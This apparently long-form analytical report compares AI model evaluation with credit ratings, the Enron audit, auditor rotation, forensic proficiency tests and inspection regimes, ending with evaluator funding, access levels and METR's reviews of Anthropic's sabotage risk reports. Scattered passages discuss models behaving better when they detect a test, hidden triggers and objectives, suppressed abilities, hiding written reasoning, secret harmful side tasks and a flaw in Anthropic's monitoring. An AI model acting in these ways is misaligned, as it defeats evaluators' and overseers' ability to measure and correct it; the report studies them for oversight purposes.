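Companies choose these loans, and those that expect to do well may accept harsher terms. Herpfer and Maturana dealt with this partly by comparing the same loan at different times, after its terms had been fixed. To check whether companies were hiding bad news from the agencies, they also looked at crashes in commodity prices, when everyone could see which borrowers were in trouble. The agencies were still more lenient with borrowers for whom a downgrade would cost more. Among companies with the same rating, those with costlier downgrades were also closer to default on a standard measure of risk. Herpfer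 and Maturana concede that each result could have another explanation, but they think it improbable that a single alternative could explain them all.

Penalties don't seem to have fixed the problem. Moody's and S&P both reached large settlements with the US government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and renewed their commitment to rating quality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias in these loans weakened afterwards.

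The bias also hurts some readers more than others. Banks that made the loans charged higher interest rates when the conflict of interest was larger, but the funds that later bought the loans adjusted for it much less. If AI evaluations are similar, the public won't know which reports to discount, though people who work closely with developers will.

Charging the users of a rating instead doesn't guarantee neutrality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors' own preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias. An insurer or a campaign group that paid for an AI evaluation might similarly push for the result it preferred.

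### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company and the seventh largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001. *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reported that Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its 2000 audit, while the average among the large companies in the Dow Jones index was $9 million. Andersen also did extensive consulting work for Enron, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether this had compromised Andersen's independence.

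*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) criticised Enron's board for letting its outside auditor, Andersen, also do consulting and internal audit work. Enron had kept billions of dollars of activity off its books to make its finances look better. Andersen told Congress that it had made "honest errors", including a misjudgement about one off-the-books partnership, according to *Andersen in second Enron probe* (Accountancy Age, 2001). But Andersen had briefed the board about high-risk areas in Enron's accounting, so it knew of at least some of the risks.

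The case fits the theory of capture, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show what an auditor without the consulting fees would have done. A large audit fee can also mean that the accounts were complicated.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Under the Act, companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

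Prosecutors also charged Andersen itself. This removed one of the few firms able to audit many of the largest companies, as Eisenberg and Macey (2004) point out in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* The problem is worse in AI, where so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model that a regulator might hesitate to shut down an evaluator even after serious misconduct.

### Which AI results a second team could re-measure

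The Gujarat reform depended on re-measurement. A college could go to the same chimney, use the same equipment and see whether the auditor's number was roughly right. A second evaluator can check many AI evaluation results in a similar way if the developer keeps the exact version of the model available, with the same safeguards and tools, and the first evaluator records its methods in enough detail to be repeated.

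Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 95% of 1,000 harmful requests. A second team could pick 200 of those requests at random and run them again. If the report is right, the second team should usually get between about 92% and 98%. If the true rate is 85%, it will probably get between 80% and 90%, and the evaluator will need to explain the difference. The second team doesn't need to repeat the whole evaluation, just as the colleges didn't need to visit every plant.

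The same approach works for several other kinds of result, though each check leaves something out:

| Result | How a second team could check it | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of tasks | Rerun a random sample with the same settings | Whether better prompts or tools would raise the score |
| Grades given by a language model | Have experts regrade a random sample without seeing the first grades | Whether the grading criteria make sense |
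| A way around a safeguard | Repeat the steps | How many other ways exist |
| Share of transcripts in which an agent broke a rule | Draw a new random sample from the raw record | Rule-breaking that the record doesn't show |
| Summary of a staff survey | Compare it with the original answers | Whether the staff were right |
| Conclusion that the overall risk is very low | No direct measurement exists | Whether the conclusion is true |

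METR's reading of Anthropic's staff survey was an informal check of this kind. The flaw a METR employee found in Anthropic's monitoring system would be even easier to check, since anyone with the right access could repeat the steps. It is generally easier to confirm a reported fault than to confirm that there are none.

Measuring again catches false or careless reports, but not faults in the method. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off later. The colleges' surprise visits partly addressed this problem. If an AI model behaves better whenever it detects a test, a second team that runs the same test will get the same falsely reassuring result.

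The second team may also confirm an answer that is accurate but addresses too narrow a question. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a US government agency regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, a gap that outside researchers exposed by asking a different question.

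Other parts of the Gujarat reform would be harder to copy. Random assignment worked with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of frontier developers exist, and few evaluators can test their models. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a client is costly, as in financial auditing, assignments should probably last longer than a year. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, and more truthful AI evaluations might change little if nobody acts on them.

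Similar reforms may also improve AI evaluation less than they improved auditing in Gujarat. Auditors there often seem to have made up their readings, which left a lot of room for improvement. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators fabricate results, and a reform designed to stop fabrication would help less with an evaluator that reports honestly but chooses an easy test.

For overall judgements of risk, credit ratings are probably a better comparison than pollution. Like those judgements, a rating is about the future, and nobody can check it when it is issued. But agencies rate thousands of bonds and some default, so researchers can eventually see whether the ratings were too generous. AI evaluators could make some of their judgements checkable by attaching predictions to them, for example that outside users will not find a way around a certain safeguard within six months. Such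 predictions would help little with the gravest risks. An evaluator that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, when the true figure is one in fifty, will most likely see no catastrophe, and there are too few frontier models for the error to show in a track record.

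## Rotation, self-evaluation and outside inspection of auditors

Gujarat's old audit system barred auditors from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. This rotation rule probably did little about the main reason for leniency, because each new auditor still depended on the plant for its fee.

Other professions have long experience with rotation, and also with self-evaluation, outside inspection and tests of skill. These remedies act on different failures:

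| Remedy | Incompetence | Capture | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the firm | Helps only if the new firm is better | Ends personal ties and any hope of keeping the client for good | The new firm may notice what the old one missed |
| Replacing the lead person | Helps only if the new person is better | Ends personal ties, but the firm still wants to keep the client | The new person may notice, but usually inherits the firm's methods |
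| Periodic self-evaluation | Finds gaps the evaluator can recognise | Does very little | Finds slips and outdated methods |
| Outside inspection | Finds poor work | Exposes leniency, if the inspectors are independent | Finds errors that show in the file |
| Tests with known answers | Measure skill directly | Do little if the evaluator knows it is a test | Show how often errors happen |

### Rotation rules for financial auditors

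Rotation breaks up familiarity between auditor and client. It also sets an end date, so an auditor who has to leave next year can't earn a renewal by being lenient and knows that a successor will soon review the same accounts.

In the European Union, Regulation 537/2014 requires a listed company, bank or insurer to replace its audit firm after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm then can't audit the company again for four years. The partners in charge of the audit must step down from it after seven years and wait three years before returning.

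In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the lead audit partner, and the partner who reviews the lead's work, from serving the same client for more than five years in a row, but their firm can stay indefinitely. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that the Act created, asked for comments on a limit for firms. Companies and audit firms objected strongly. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to forbid such a limit. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped the idea in 2014.

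Cost was one of the main objections to firm rotation. When the US General Accounting Office studied rotation in 2003, most large audit firms estimated that it would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%. The firms had an interest in the answer, but a new auditor does have more to learn.

Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care and food, and found that only a minority require auditors to rotate.

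### What happens when the auditor changes

There is good evidence that familiarity makes auditors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Researchers have to separate this leniency from real improvement, since a factory may have fixed the faults the same inspector found last time. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which credit rating teams made less accurate judgements when they dealt with the client directly.

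It is less clear that forced rotation solves the problem. Some of the most direct evidence in its favour comes from *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014), which uses Chinese records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make a company accept before it publishes its accounts. Outsiders normally don't see these adjustments, so most researchers have to infer audit quality from the published accounts alone.

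Using data from 2006 to 2010, they found that adjustments were more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed problems that the departing partner had missed, while the departing partner had good reason to fix problems before a successor took over. Both effects appeared only around the handover, so they don't show that rotation improves audits in the years between handovers.

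American results are weaker. Raji and colleagues describe a study that found few benefits from partner rotation, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner arrived. These corrections also suggest that newcomers notice old mistakes.

Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms after at most nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less, and made up the discount with higher fees later. Outgoing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their last year. Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years, which suggests that new firms missed things while they were learning.

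But another Italian study, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounting in the three years before they had to leave. South Korea limited audit firms to six years from 2006 and abandoned the rule a few years later. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found no significant change in audit quality there, though audits took more hours and cost more.

Most of these studies use a rough method, estimating audit quality from patterns in company accounts. Still, rotating partners seems to help a little, while rotating firms has clear costs and doubtful benefits. The improvements cluster around the handover, in China for both the outgoing and incoming partners and in Italy for the departing firm. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from a second person checking the work, or from the first person expecting that check. If so, an evaluator could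 get much of the benefit by having someone else recheck some of its files, without losing its knowledge of the client.

That knowledge can be valuable. If an evaluator needs three months to learn a client's systems, replacing it every year means spending a quarter of all evaluation time on learning, while replacing it every five years reduces this to 5%. Research on food safety inspectors, which Raji and colleagues also cite, shows the same trade-off. Frequent contact with a facility can make inspectors more expert, but it also makes social pressure and even bribery more likely.

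### Evaluators who review their own work

Internal auditors, who check the company that employs them, have some of the most developed rules for self-evaluation. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, require an audit department to monitor its own work, assess itself periodically, and have a qualified, independent outsider lead an external assessment at least every five years. The department can meet the external requirement more cheaply by assessing itself and having an outsider validate the result, but the outsider then starts from the department's own view of what matters.

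The auditing profession doesn't rely on self-assessment alone, and research on doctors suggests that this is wise. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of their own competence and external measures of it. In 13 of the comparisons there was little or no relationship, or an inverse one. Several studies found that self-assessments were least accurate among the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones.

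Rating one's own competence is harder than checking finished work against a list, so the results for doctors may understate how well structured reviews work. An AI evaluator that reviews its own reports can find a wrong sample size, a missing transcript or a test that nobody ran. It can also find past underestimates by retesting models. If it reported last year that a model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the same model completes 45% with this year's prompts and tools, the evaluator knows that it underestimated the model and by how much.

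Self-evaluation fails when the reviewer shares the bias that caused the mistake. An evaluator might leave out a kind of attack because it thinks no real attacker would bother with it. When it reviews the report a year later, the same belief will make the omission seem reasonable. More careful reviewing doesn't help, because the fault is in the reviewer's standard. The evaluator needs something outside its own judgement to show it the mistake, such as a real attack of that kind or a colleague who disagrees.

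People are also poor at suspecting their own bias. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*. 71% thought bias was a cause for concern in forensic science generally, but only 26% thought so about their own judgements.

As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues suggest that when evaluators work inside an AI developer, others from their evaluation organisation who don't work there should periodically review their findings. These reviewers haven't spent months alongside the developer's engineers, so they could catch leniency that comes from personal ties. But they have the same employer as the evaluators and often the same outlook. If the organisation is afraid of losing access to the developer, the reviewers will be too.

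### Inspectors and the files they choose

American accounting firms used to inspect each other. In the weeks after Enron's collapse, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, conducted by Deloitte & Touche, another large firm. Andersen stopped auditing within the year. Peer reviewers have the necessary expertise, but they know they will be reviewed in turn, and in a profession with only a few large firms, they all have a reason to be lenient.

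The PCAOB replaced this system for the auditors of listed companies. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and examine parts of the files. They found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 40% of the audits they examined in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

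The 39% is the rate among audits the PCAOB inspected, not among all American audits. The PCAOB picks most files because it thinks something is likely to be wrong with them, and only some at random. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits. Of the 200 risky ones, 40% are deficient, and of the other 800, 10% are, so the overall rate is 16%. If inspectors examine 80 risky audits and 20 others, they should expect to find a rate of 34%. The reported rate can also change from year to year just because inspectors choose audits differently.

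A company's accounts may be correct even if the auditor didn't do enough work to know it, so a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors can also miss deficiencies because they read only parts of a file.

Choosing risky files makes sense for a regulator looking for bad work, but measuring how reliable auditors are requires a random sample. Kalkar and colleagues want the inspectors of AI evaluators to review a mix of randomly selected evaluations, high-consequence ones and those that drew credible complaints. If the inspectors published the results for the random group separately, the public would get an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

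Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, but some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect those companies' auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Access was not assigned at random, so other differences between countries could explain part of the gap. But the result fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors became more accurate at other plants after a college had checked one of their readings.

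Auditors may also improve only the files they expect inspectors to read. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff reworked the files for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Some of the PCAOB employees who leaked the lists hoped for jobs at KPMG, so the case also involved regulatory capture.

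Surprise inspections make this kind of preparation harder. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. Patients there at the time benefited, but an inspector who sees the wards only then will overestimate how clean they are during the rest of the year.

### Cases with known answers

An inspector who reads an audit file can see whether the auditor followed procedure, but often can't tell whether the conclusion was right. Forensic laboratories address this with proficiency tests, in which examiners receive prints, bullets or other samples from a test provider that already knows the answers.

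In a 1995 fingerprint test by the company Collaborative Testing Services, only 68 of 156 participants got every answer right, and 34 matched at least one print to the wrong person. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues found far fewer false matches in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), for which they gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person, and 85% of examiners made that mistake at least once.

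The study also found that no two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would have caught every one, and most of the wrongly excluded matches too. Fingerprint examiners evidently share few blind spots of this kind, but AI evaluators who use the same public tests may share more.

Most laboratories tell examiners when they are taking a test, so they can take extra care or ask a colleague. A few hide the tests instead. The Houston Forensic Science Center, for example, has slipped mock cases into its normal casework since 2015. Financial auditing offers some reason to prefer hidden tests, since the KPMG settlement also covered employees who had shared answers to internal training exams.

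Kalkar and colleagues propose the forensic model for AI evaluators, with tests from accredited providers and, where feasible, test cases hidden in routine work. They want the tests to cover both whether evaluators can apply a method and whether they can recognise that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. This is useful because an evaluator that always reports a fault would otherwise do well on a test full of faults.

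Something close to such a test already exists. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without knowing what it was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, had only an ordinary customer's access, without the model's internals or training data. One model and four teams are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the exercise shows that proficiency tests can examine auditors' access as well as the auditors themselves. An evaluator that fails under a developer's normal terms but succeeds with more access has a strong case for requesting that access.

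Hiding a test from an evaluator is easy if the work consists of reading transcripts. A test provider could add 50 transcripts with known rule-breaking to a real batch. If the evaluator found 45 of them, its true detection rate for similar faults would probably be between 78% and 97%. Hiding a whole faulty model is much harder, because evaluators usually know which company they are working with and which model it is about to release, and the developer would have to help with the deception.

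An evaluator that passes inspection may still reach unsound conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly even when the method can't support the conclusion. Forensic science has separate reviews of whether a technique works, and AI evaluation would need them too.

### Who wants AI evaluators to rotate

Charnock and colleagues cautiously propose that evaluators "could be required to rotate between successive reviews", or to wait before taking a job with the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. They don't set a maximum tenure or say whether the evaluating organisation or only its staff should change, and they warn that rotation sacrifices continuity and may need more evaluators than exist. However, they mainly recommend that evaluators stay inside developers continuously, because systems change too quickly for occasional visits.

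Kalkar and colleagues use "rotation" in a different sense. In their scheme, an independent administrator assigns each job to a qualified evaluator, and if several qualify, "transparent rotation or competitive selection" should keep the same ones from always getting the work. This would help new evaluators enter the field, but it doesn't limit how long one evaluator can keep returning to the same developer. Raji and colleagues would let an oversight board decide whether to require rotation at all.

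Kalkar and colleagues also make the proposal closest to periodic self-evaluation. They say that evaluators need "processes for reassessing, revising, or retiring methods" when evidence shows that those methods missed something or rest on unsupported assumptions. This applies even if the AI system hasn't changed, because the method may have been wrong all along. They leave the interval between reassessments as a question for research. Internal auditors can go up to five years between external assessments, which would be far too long in a field where leading developers release a new model about every two months.

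They recommend outside inspection more firmly. An oversight body would accept each evaluation it examines, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. If the conclusions lacked support, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator that failed seriously or repeatedly could not get new work. The oversight body would not do evaluations itself, so it would never have to inspect its own work or a competitor's.

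Brundage and colleagues suggest a more demanding inspection, in which a separate auditor with equivalent access repeats the audit. They also want regular public reports on how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Repeating an audit tests much more than reading the file, since the second auditor may try something the first did not. But the developer would have to grant the same deep access twice and keep the old version of the model available. For a conclusion about the risk of a whole company, repeating a few of the most important steps may be more practical.

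### Whether rotation would work with so few evaluators

The number of evaluators a developer needs depends on how long each may stay and how long it must then keep away. Under the EU's limits of ten years on and four off, two audit firms can alternate. If AI evaluators could stay for only one year and then had to wait two, each developer would need three. Each of them would need the right skills, enough security to handle confidential material, free staff at the right time and no disqualifying ties to the developer. In some specialities, such as biological weapons, there may not be three evaluators who meet these conditions.

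Replacing the organisation could also make evaluations worse while the newcomer is learning, as seems to have happened in Italy. One of METR's employees found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system that METR thought would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A replacement would have to acquire that knowledge. But an evaluator's knowledge of a developer's systems goes out of date quickly, so AI evaluators may lose less by moving on than financial auditors do.

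A developer could also abuse a rotation rule. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings could dismiss the evaluator and describe this as good practice. A fixed term would protect the evaluator better if the developer couldn't end it early. If the term also can't be renewed, the evaluator can't lose a renewal over an adverse report. A member of its staff might still lose a job offer from the developer, which is why Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, can't work for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. However, such rules make it harder to recruit evaluators.

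Rotating the lead staff looks like the better choice for now. It ends the closest personal ties, and the people who stay can teach the newcomer how the developer's systems work. The EU regulation similarly requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff in phases rather than all at once. An AI evaluation team of two or three people could replace one person each year. Rotating staff wouldn't help if the whole organisation had become too friendly with the developer or too dependent on it.

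A second evaluator working alongside the first could help with that, and would find mistakes sooner than a replacement would. In the earlier example, two evaluators each miss 20 of 100 serious faults, independently, so that both miss 4. If the second replaces the first after a year, the 16 faults that only the first missed will have gone unnoticed for that year, during which the developer may have released half a dozen models. If the two work at the same time, the second catches those 16 from the start.

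Two full evaluations cost about twice as much as one and use up scarce experts. A cheaper option would be to keep the first evaluator, rotate its lead staff, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random share of the work. The first evaluator would then always have to expect questions about its work. Expecting such questions from a successor seems to have made auditors in China and Italy more careful. Someone other than the developer should choose the second evaluator, which should use its own methods.

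## Who evaluates AI today: funding, access and known errors

Developers run most of the evaluations they cite in system cards, the public documents they release with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 were external, or roughly two external evaluations per system card.

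### Who pays the evaluators

The same few external evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports these evaluators. Some funders would recur even if funding were allocated by chance, but researchers found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

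Evaluators can develop the same blind spots when they share a funder. Funders choose organisations whose approach they find convincing, so an evaluator that worries about a different kind of risk may never get started. Evaluators with the same main funder could also all lose that funding in the same year.

The researchers mapped who funded the evaluators but not what the evaluators found, so none of this proves that funding changes results. Testing for an effect would require comparing findings about the same model from evaluators with different funders, much as Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds.

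The map also covers only what people disclose. It omits private payments and any evaluations that developers left out of their system cards, perhaps because the results were unwelcome. The true internal share could be higher than 68%, since companies run many tests they never publish, or lower, since outsiders test models after release and no system card mentions that work.

Developers also give more attention to some subjects than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 evaluation sources from third parties. It found that developers' reporting on bias, privacy, labour and similar subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining in areas such as environmental impact.

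Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests models and tracks trends in AI, publishes more about its funding than most evaluators. Its *Funders* page lists about $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96%. The page also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations Epoch has worked with, but doesn't include the amounts they paid.

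Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters more. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a stake in the success of an industry it measures. An evaluator that had the same ties but didn't disclose them would look more independent than Epoch does.

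### Shared staff, networks and views

Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). Her work there included evaluating advanced models, which few other places could have taught her to do. This kind of background makes an evaluator more competent, but it also means she may have to criticise former colleagues.

Contact between evaluators and developers continues during evaluations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Before the official review began, a few METR staff had commented informally, as individuals, on drafts of what became Anthropic's report. METR later considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own collection of AI misbehaviour,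 but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the monitors were meant to detect other kinds of behaviour. The reason was good, but the developer's staff still helped decide whether an outsider should test the developer's safeguards. Readers know about both episodes only because METR described them.

Evaluators also have ties to each other. Epoch lists METR as a partner and worked on a software engineering benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for it in 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, specialised third-party auditors are few, new and based in the United States and Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people from the Global South are underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impacts. Shared assumptions can easily go unexamined in a field this small.

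*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay that criticises the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, argues that evaluators assume a developer may go ahead until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. It also points out that UK AISI says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. If the essay is right, even an honest and skilled evaluator can end up helping developers, because people read a report without alarming findings as permission to continue.

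An evaluator could answer that developers would release their models anyway, and that without evaluations nobody would have the evidence to stop them. It's hard to tell whether this outlook comes from capture. Kwak's theory predicts that evaluators will adopt the industry's view of what is reasonable, but people can also reach that view on their own.

Shared outlooks could also affect future funding. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic employees who donate to AI safety share sources of information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Even without coordinating, they might favour similar organisations and neglect the same critics. The author concedes that some employees probably criticise the company, that staff of drug companies donate to critics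 of their industry, and that government funding is growing. The argument is still a prediction, but the author offers ways to test it.

Social ties are weak evidence about any particular evaluator. It is fairer to look at what the evaluator published and what it could have found.

### What different levels of access reveal

Researchers who probe a model without the developer's agreement risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, according to work cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

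Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort access to the model by how far the evaluator can see inside:

- With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning.
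- With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data.
- With white-box access, they can view and change the model's internal states, and control how further training alters it.

Black-box access can still be much better than a customer's if the developer removes the model's refusals and filters, as UK AISI asks. With those in place, an evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Even without them, nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of. A model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and an evaluator who never tries that phrase will miss the problem. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists other things black-box tests can't reliably detect, including abilities that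 a model suppresses and hazardous knowledge that its developer failed to remove.

Grey-box access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who runs the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This works only for answers the evaluator can write out in advance, so it supplements ordinary testing.

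Evaluators with white-box access can look inside a model for signs of an ability even if it never appears in the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to allow the most accurate evaluations, but it also carries the greatest risk of stolen or leaked trade secrets. Even grey-box access can let a skilled outsider work out details of the model's size and design. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with technical and legal safeguards, some of which are already common in other industries.

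Evaluators also benefit from information about the training data, the tools and settings of the released system, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. An evaluator who knows that the training data included material on dangerous viruses knows to ask about it. Full transcripts of the developer's tests can reveal whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. A developer may instead offer only a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but an outsider can't check it.

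Time is often the scarcest of the three. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change in the meantime, so the public gets a different version from the one evaluated.

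More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For instance, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer runs. But complete documentation won't help much with finding a hidden trigger if the evaluator can only send prompts, and full internal access is of little use to a team that has only three days.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

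| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Models with a sudden jump in abilities, or releases that depend on the result |

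They think these levels match three standards in the European code. The code's labels are confusing, though, because "best practice" corresponds to AL1, the lowest level, and "state of the art" to AL2. A developer could therefore truthfully claim best practice without letting evaluators see inside the model.

Readers need to know the access level to judge how much a clean report is worth.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

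METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. It mostly examined Anthropic's documents and arguments, so information mattered more than access to the model.

For the October review, METR read the full risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples from its tests of the model's behaviour, and evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a certain threshold of ability. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

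METR wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview can't confirm much. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had used for the new model than for earlier ones.

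Asking for details was still useful. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to hide it, and part of Anthropic's safety argument depended on the model being unable to do that. METR asked for more detail, which someone with only the public version would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

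METR also compared the full and public versions. The October redactions were small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from each other. METR judged them reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one. Only the redactions about computing power and model differences affected METR's assessment, and Anthropic added a summary of some of that missing information at METR's suggestion.

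METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

A review of redactions covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed, so METR's review did not cover facts that Anthropic never put in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in March, and METR did not review whether those answers belonged in the public report. In one answer, Anthropic said that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This answer made METR slightly less worried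 about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered faults.

In another answer, Anthropic said that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks, which reassured METR considerably.

METR's list of objections shrank each time Anthropic revised a report. An earlier draft of the October review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. In March, METR removed 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones from its updated review. The numbers would fall if the developer fixed its mistakes, but also if the evaluator became more lenient. METR published both versions of the March and May reviews and listed the issues it had removed, so readers can judge those changes for themselves, but for October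 they have only the totals.

Small changes can greatly alter the summary that most people read. In the summary of its original May review, METR listed Anthropic's miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. In the updated summary, METR assumes the miscount is corrected and reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the original to readers.

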